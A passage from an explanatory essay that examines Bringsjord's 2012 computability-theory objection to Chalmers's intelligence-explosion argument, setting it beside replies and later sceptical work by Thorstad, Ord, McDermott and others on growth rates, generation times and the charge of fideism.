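Aaronson reports in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the 748th busy beaver number, and that they may fail at an earlier one. To go further, people would need new axioms and a way to tell that they were the right ones. Bringsjord and his colleagues draw on Gödel's suggestion that the number of states of the mind, though finite at every stage, might grow without limit. But having more states wouldn't by itself enable people to identify the right axioms. Step 2 amounts to the claim that people will always find them, and anyone who thinks that people are Turing machines has no reason to grant that.

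Bringsjord could answer that he promised only a formidable argument, and that the success at n = 5 makes step 2 more credible. That success rules out the possibility that people were stuck at n = 4, but it doesn't favour hypercomputation over a Turing machine that gets stuck at a much larger n.

### Who has to prove what?

In a commentary printed with the companion chapter, the futurist Michael Anissimov argues that people are not at M3. He says that Occam's razor and decades of cognitive science favour treating the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine. He also combines the Church–Turing thesis with the widely held view that intelligence consists of algorithms, which together imply that an ordinary computer could be intelligent. He suspects that the opposite view comes from a wish to see humans as special, as did earlier beliefs that an immaterial soul moves the body or that humans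 are separate from the animals.

Bringsjord has a good answer on the chapter's own terms. The chapter only supposes that people are at M3, so evidence that they probably aren't does not make the equivalence premise certain. He can also say that the Church–Turing thesis supports Anissimov's conclusion less than Anissimov suggests. Toby Ord's *Hypercomputation* (2002) explains that the thesis doesn't show that a Turing machine can simulate every process that might go on in a brain. Anissimov therefore also needs the claim that intelligence consists of algorithms, which the two sides dispute. Still, the evidence from cognitive science makes the scenario less probable, and the less probable it is, the less it weakens Chalmers's argument.

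Rapaport argues that showing some part of cognition is not computable requires a mathematical argument like the one for the halting problem. Many people have offered such arguments, but none has won general acceptance, so he concludes that there is currently no logical reason to think that AI will fail. He makes a possible exception for conscious experience, which Chalmers's behavioural measure of intelligence leaves out.

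Bringsjord can reply that nobody has proved that all of cognition is computable either, as Rapaport acknowledges. Rapaport also suggests that "cognition" may be too informal a notion for any proof about it to be possible. If so, there would be no accepted proof that people hypercompute even if they did, so the lack of one is weak evidence that they don't. This reply leaves open the possibility that people are at M3. But in the secondary argument Bringsjord claims that they actually are, which requires positive evidence.

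### If brains can do it, why not machines?

In his fourth reply, Chalmers grants for the sake of argument that people are at M3. He then argues, much as he had in answering Penrose, that if people are natural systems, engineers could use the same non-computational processes in an artificial system, and the resulting AI would be at M3 too. He says Bringsjord simply assumes that our resources for creating AI are at M2, and that there is little reason to believe this if we are at M3 ourselves. Indeed, if people are super-Turing, parents already produce super-Turing systems without knowing how they work.

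Chalmers's premise allows any artificial system, not only an ordinary computer. Bringsjord could insist that "AI" means an ordinary computer, and the secondary argument, if sound, would then matter a great deal, because nearly everyone is building that kind of AI. But Bringsjord's 2009 paper leaves room for other kinds, suggesting that researchers working on general intelligence might "press forward in the hope of devising new formalisms" equal to the task.

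He could also say that engineers may not learn to use such processes within the centuries that Chalmers allows. This answer is stronger because it also weakens Chalmers's main support for the equivalence premise. A brain emulation on an ordinary computer would leave out whatever made the brain super-Turing, so engineers would first have to discover the process and then learn to build with it. We can't work out how long that would take from computability theory, because it depends on physics and engineering.

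Finally, Bringsjord could deny that people are wholly natural systems. No amount of engineering would then be guaranteed to reproduce what they do. But if nobody can reproduce the human mind, the equivalence premise fails whatever class of functions the mind computes, and Bringsjord no longer needs the theorem about M2 and M3.

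## How does the objection compare with other doubts about an intelligence explosion?

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen usually think that it will take much longer than enthusiasts expect, or that the case for it is weak. Bringsjord's objection is unusual because it relies on computability theory and, if correct, would mean that the explosion is impossible.

### The other sceptics of 2012

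Chalmers counted about four of the 26 commentaries on his article as firmly in favour of the singularity, about eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. Four of the seven sceptics rejected his conclusion without saying much about his premises. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen that it would lack a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn that it would lack a culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could provide whatever intelligence turns out to need, for instance by giving an AI a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought that people would need complete knowledge of themselves to design something more intelligent. Chalmers replied that they could emulate a brain, or evolve an AI, without understanding how it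 worked.

The mild sceptics raised different points. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that we probably live in a simulation, and that its creators would destroy us before we could threaten them. Such destruction would be a defeater. The economist Robin Hanson found the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers pointed out that a gain of three IQ points per decade adds only 90 points in three centuries, which is AI+ at best.

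The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. His reply also gives a reason to resist Bringsjord's preferred measure, computational class, which is not centred on humans but does not depend on most of what people value in a clever colleague.

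Besides Bringsjord, only two wholehearted sceptics engaged with the premises in detail. Arkady Plotnitsky, from cultural studies, attacked the equivalence premise, arguing that the brain may be too complex to emulate before long and evolution too complex to imitate. Chalmers replied that his timescale allows centuries and that artificial evolution need only produce intelligence, by whatever route. Plotnitsky's doubt is therefore mostly about how long it would take to create AI.

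The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the amplification premise in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), arguing that a series of improvements, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of the chain, whose minimum step δ keeps the gains from shrinking this way. McDermott also objected that no method of improving AI can be extended forever. Chalmers answered that he used extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough.

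Chalmers is right about the logic, but McDermott's worry still applies. A definition can't make machines improve, and if real gains shrink, eventually no machine will be able to build a successor that is better by δ. That matters only if it happens before AI++. Suppose AI++ is 100 points above the human level on some scale, and each gain is half the one before. If the first gain is 60 points, the third machine is 105 points above the human level and counts as AI++, even though no machine ever gets past 120. If the first gain is 10 points, no machine gets past 20.

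So McDermott needs evidence about how quickly gains shrink, and such evidence can exist. Bringsjord's theorem needs no such evidence, but it only sets a limit at the boundary of M2. He would still have to show that AI++ lies beyond it.

### Is belief in the singularity a matter of faith?

The companion chapter makes a separate charge against people who believe in the singularity. In an abstract for the chapter, Bringsjord and Bringsjord ask what could justify belief in something both "weighty" and "unseen", meaning enormously important and never observed. The finished chapter adds that the event is "temporally removed", or distant in time. The singularity has all three features, as do the chapter's main examples, the miracles of Christianity.

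The abstract describes three views about when people ought to hold beliefs of this kind:

- Rationalists require a deductive proof or argument.
- Empiricists require direct perception of the being or event.
- Fideists think people ought to believe without evidence, or even against it.

Each view has stricter and looser versions. A strong rationalist demands a proof, for example, while a moderate one accepts an "evident" argument. Bringsjord and Bringsjord say that the abstract arguments for the singularity fail, and that the evidence available in 2011 counted against it, since a bright toddler used language far better than any computer. They conclude that believers are fideists. They grant that fideism has had serious defenders in religion, such as Kierkegaard, but doubt that anyone should take it seriously in science or engineering.

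The chapter argues that believers in the singularity are fideists whatever happens, and it explicitly does not conclude that the singularity won't happen. If an intelligence explosion began tomorrow, it would refute the journal paper but not the chapter's charge of fideism.

The force of the charge depends on how strict a standard of evidence it applies. Hardly any forecast of a new technology could meet the strictest standards, because nobody can perceive a future event or prove that engineers will succeed. By those standards, an engineer who in 1960 expected a Moon landing would have been a fideist. Looser standards allow arguments that are merely probable, so critics would have to show that Chalmers's premises are improbable, not just uncertain. Language models also now converse far better than toddlers do, so by the objection's own reasoning the comparison with toddlers should count in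 favour of the singularity.

Vinge, in his commentary on the chapter, agreed that pure rationalism doesn't help in discussing the singularity, but thought it was of little use anywhere outside mathematics. Scientists do better by combining reasoning with well-chosen experiments, which are rarely possible when the subject is future technology. Planners therefore consider several scenarios and watch for warning signs and benchmarks to learn which one is unfolding. Vinge didn't mind if some of the people involved acted partly on faith. He thought that without such people there would be fewer failed ventures but also fewer innovations.

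This is a good reply for people who only want to prepare, since people can plan for a flood without believing that one is coming. Chalmers gave a similar reply to McDermott, who thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important topics. Chalmers wrote that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. The charge of fideism is fair against people who are sure that the singularity will come, and Vinge doesn't really try to defend them.

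### Could intelligence grow fast enough for long enough?

Later sceptics have mostly argued about speed and dates. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, wrote in 2026 that AI was nowhere near the singularity, though he allowed in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that superintelligence might arrive someday, "most likely not this decade".

Thorstad (2024) makes the fullest philosophical case about speed in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, so his argument, like Bringsjord's main one, is about progress beyond that level. He argues that defenders of the hypothesis need to show that intelligence will keep growing at an exponential or faster rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and that they haven't shown this. He doesn't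 claim that progress beyond the human level is physically impossible.

He thinks this claim is extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen.
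- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program but not the remaining tenth, the whole program can become at most ten times faster.
- Physical limits get in the way. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into a chip makes it harder to power without overheating.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

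Thorstad also thinks Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. Chalmers had argued that a small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Thorstad's objection is strong because Chalmers needs the thesis to hold over a long series of machines.

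Thorstad warns against extending a trend too far by mentioning a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. The 1960 paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November, which has now passed.

His evidence about computing power is less secure. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the same progress is exponential if measured by those odds. Nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence.

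### How long does each generation take?

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what kinds of feedback would make AI progress explosive. In many models, a measure of AI capability, A, grows at a rate of kAʳ, where k and r are constants. If r = 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord shows that this formula leaves out a possibility in between, where the growth rate is A log A. In that case, A eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite at every date.

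These models treat feedback as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in steps. An AI helps to build its successor, the successor has to be finished, and only then can it help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
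- A grows without bound as the generations go on.

For example, if the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. But if every generation takes at least, say, a day, A stays finite at every date, however large each improvement is.

Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. An AI might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but a better training process takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over research from people, settle into fast exponential growth, and then level off. This could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would happen every year.

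Infinitely many generations in a finite time would also undermine Bringsjord's step from M2 machines to M2 successors. Each generation could run a given program for one more step and send a signal if it halted. An observer at the end would know whether the program ever halts, so the series would have solved the halting problem even though every machine was at M2. If generation times have a minimum, only finitely many generations fit in a finite time, and the series can't get past M2 this way.

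Chalmers's argument doesn't require anything so extreme. In the earlier example, steady gains of 10% took 49 generations to reach AI++. If each generation takes one year, that is 49 years, which fits his "within decades". If each takes ten years, it is 490 years, and on these figures the amplification premise is false. So the truth of the premise can depend on how long each generation takes, which computability theory doesn't cover.

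Ord also lists possible ceilings on AI, including the available energy, the best possible silicon chips, the limits of neural networks and a lack of training data. He doesn't list the boundary between M2 and M3. He thinks even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments and would find some things too chaotic to predict.

### Can AI already do AI research?

Ord lists several cases in which AI has helped develop AI. It has found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve AI systems step by step. He calls these examples minor, but adds that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having AI do more of the work of building its successor.

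These cases are relevant to doubts about speed. If the amount of work human researchers can do limits progress, that is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes, and further automation could relieve it. But Thorstad argues that good ideas are growing scarcer because of the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would run short of easy discoveries too.

AI progress is also hard to measure. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and this "time horizon" has grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, in recent years. But Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would show only that AI is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task tested, and it might still lack other abilities, such as creativity. He thinks requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times may be good policy. He also warns that measurements over a limited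 range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because growth may change later.

None of this tests Bringsjord's theorem, since all these AI systems are at M2. But if they help build more capable successors, that is the sort of progression Chalmers described, and it doesn't require any machine to leave M2.

### What happened to Bringsjord's objection?

Bringsjord has kept writing and speaking about the subject. "The Singularity Business" (2017) is about the economics of a world full of AI. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with text from 2018, he and Govindarajulu were more cautious than he had been in 2012. They left open whether Chalmers's premises are true and expected machines to keep getting smarter, though more slowly than most people think. The entry's bibliography includes neither of his 2012 papers on the singularity.

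Bringsjord was much blunter in a 2022 Mind Matters News interview, *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, where he called the singularity "a mathematical impossibility". He argued that a limit on a class of machines would mean nothing if those machines could escape it by building better ones. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't show that superintelligence lies beyond the limit. He also described the predicted gap between machines and people as infinite, whereas Chalmers's AI++ is only a finite distance above us, which may explain some of their disagreement.

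In the same interview he said that AI could not write a coherent 500-word story from a single opening sentence, except perhaps by plagiarism, and had never made a meaningful contribution to mathematics. Language models now write such stories routinely, and AI has solved famous open problems. The remark about mathematics was too strong even then, because in 1996, according to his own encyclopedia entry, an automatic theorem prover settled a conjecture about Robbins algebras that dated from the 1930s. Word on Fire, a Catholic media organisation, reports that he gave a talk on three "fatal flaws" of AI at its conference in 2024.

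Few later writers on the intelligence explosion seem to have taken up the 2012 objection. Thorstad cites five other commentators from the symposium but neither Bringsjord nor McDermott, even though his argument about diminishing returns develops a worry much like McDermott's. Ord doesn't discuss Bringsjord either. Fisher and Severini (2025) do cite Bringsjord and his coauthors in *Making AI Inevitable*, but as critics who accuse Kurzweil of arguing religiously. This is the charge of fideism, which is separate from the computability argument.

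One likely reason is that the objection gives later writers little to work on. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's reply that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class can set the theorem aside at once. Economists and AI researchers can keep collecting data on diminishing returns and generation times, but those data wouldn't show that superintelligence must be super-Turing.
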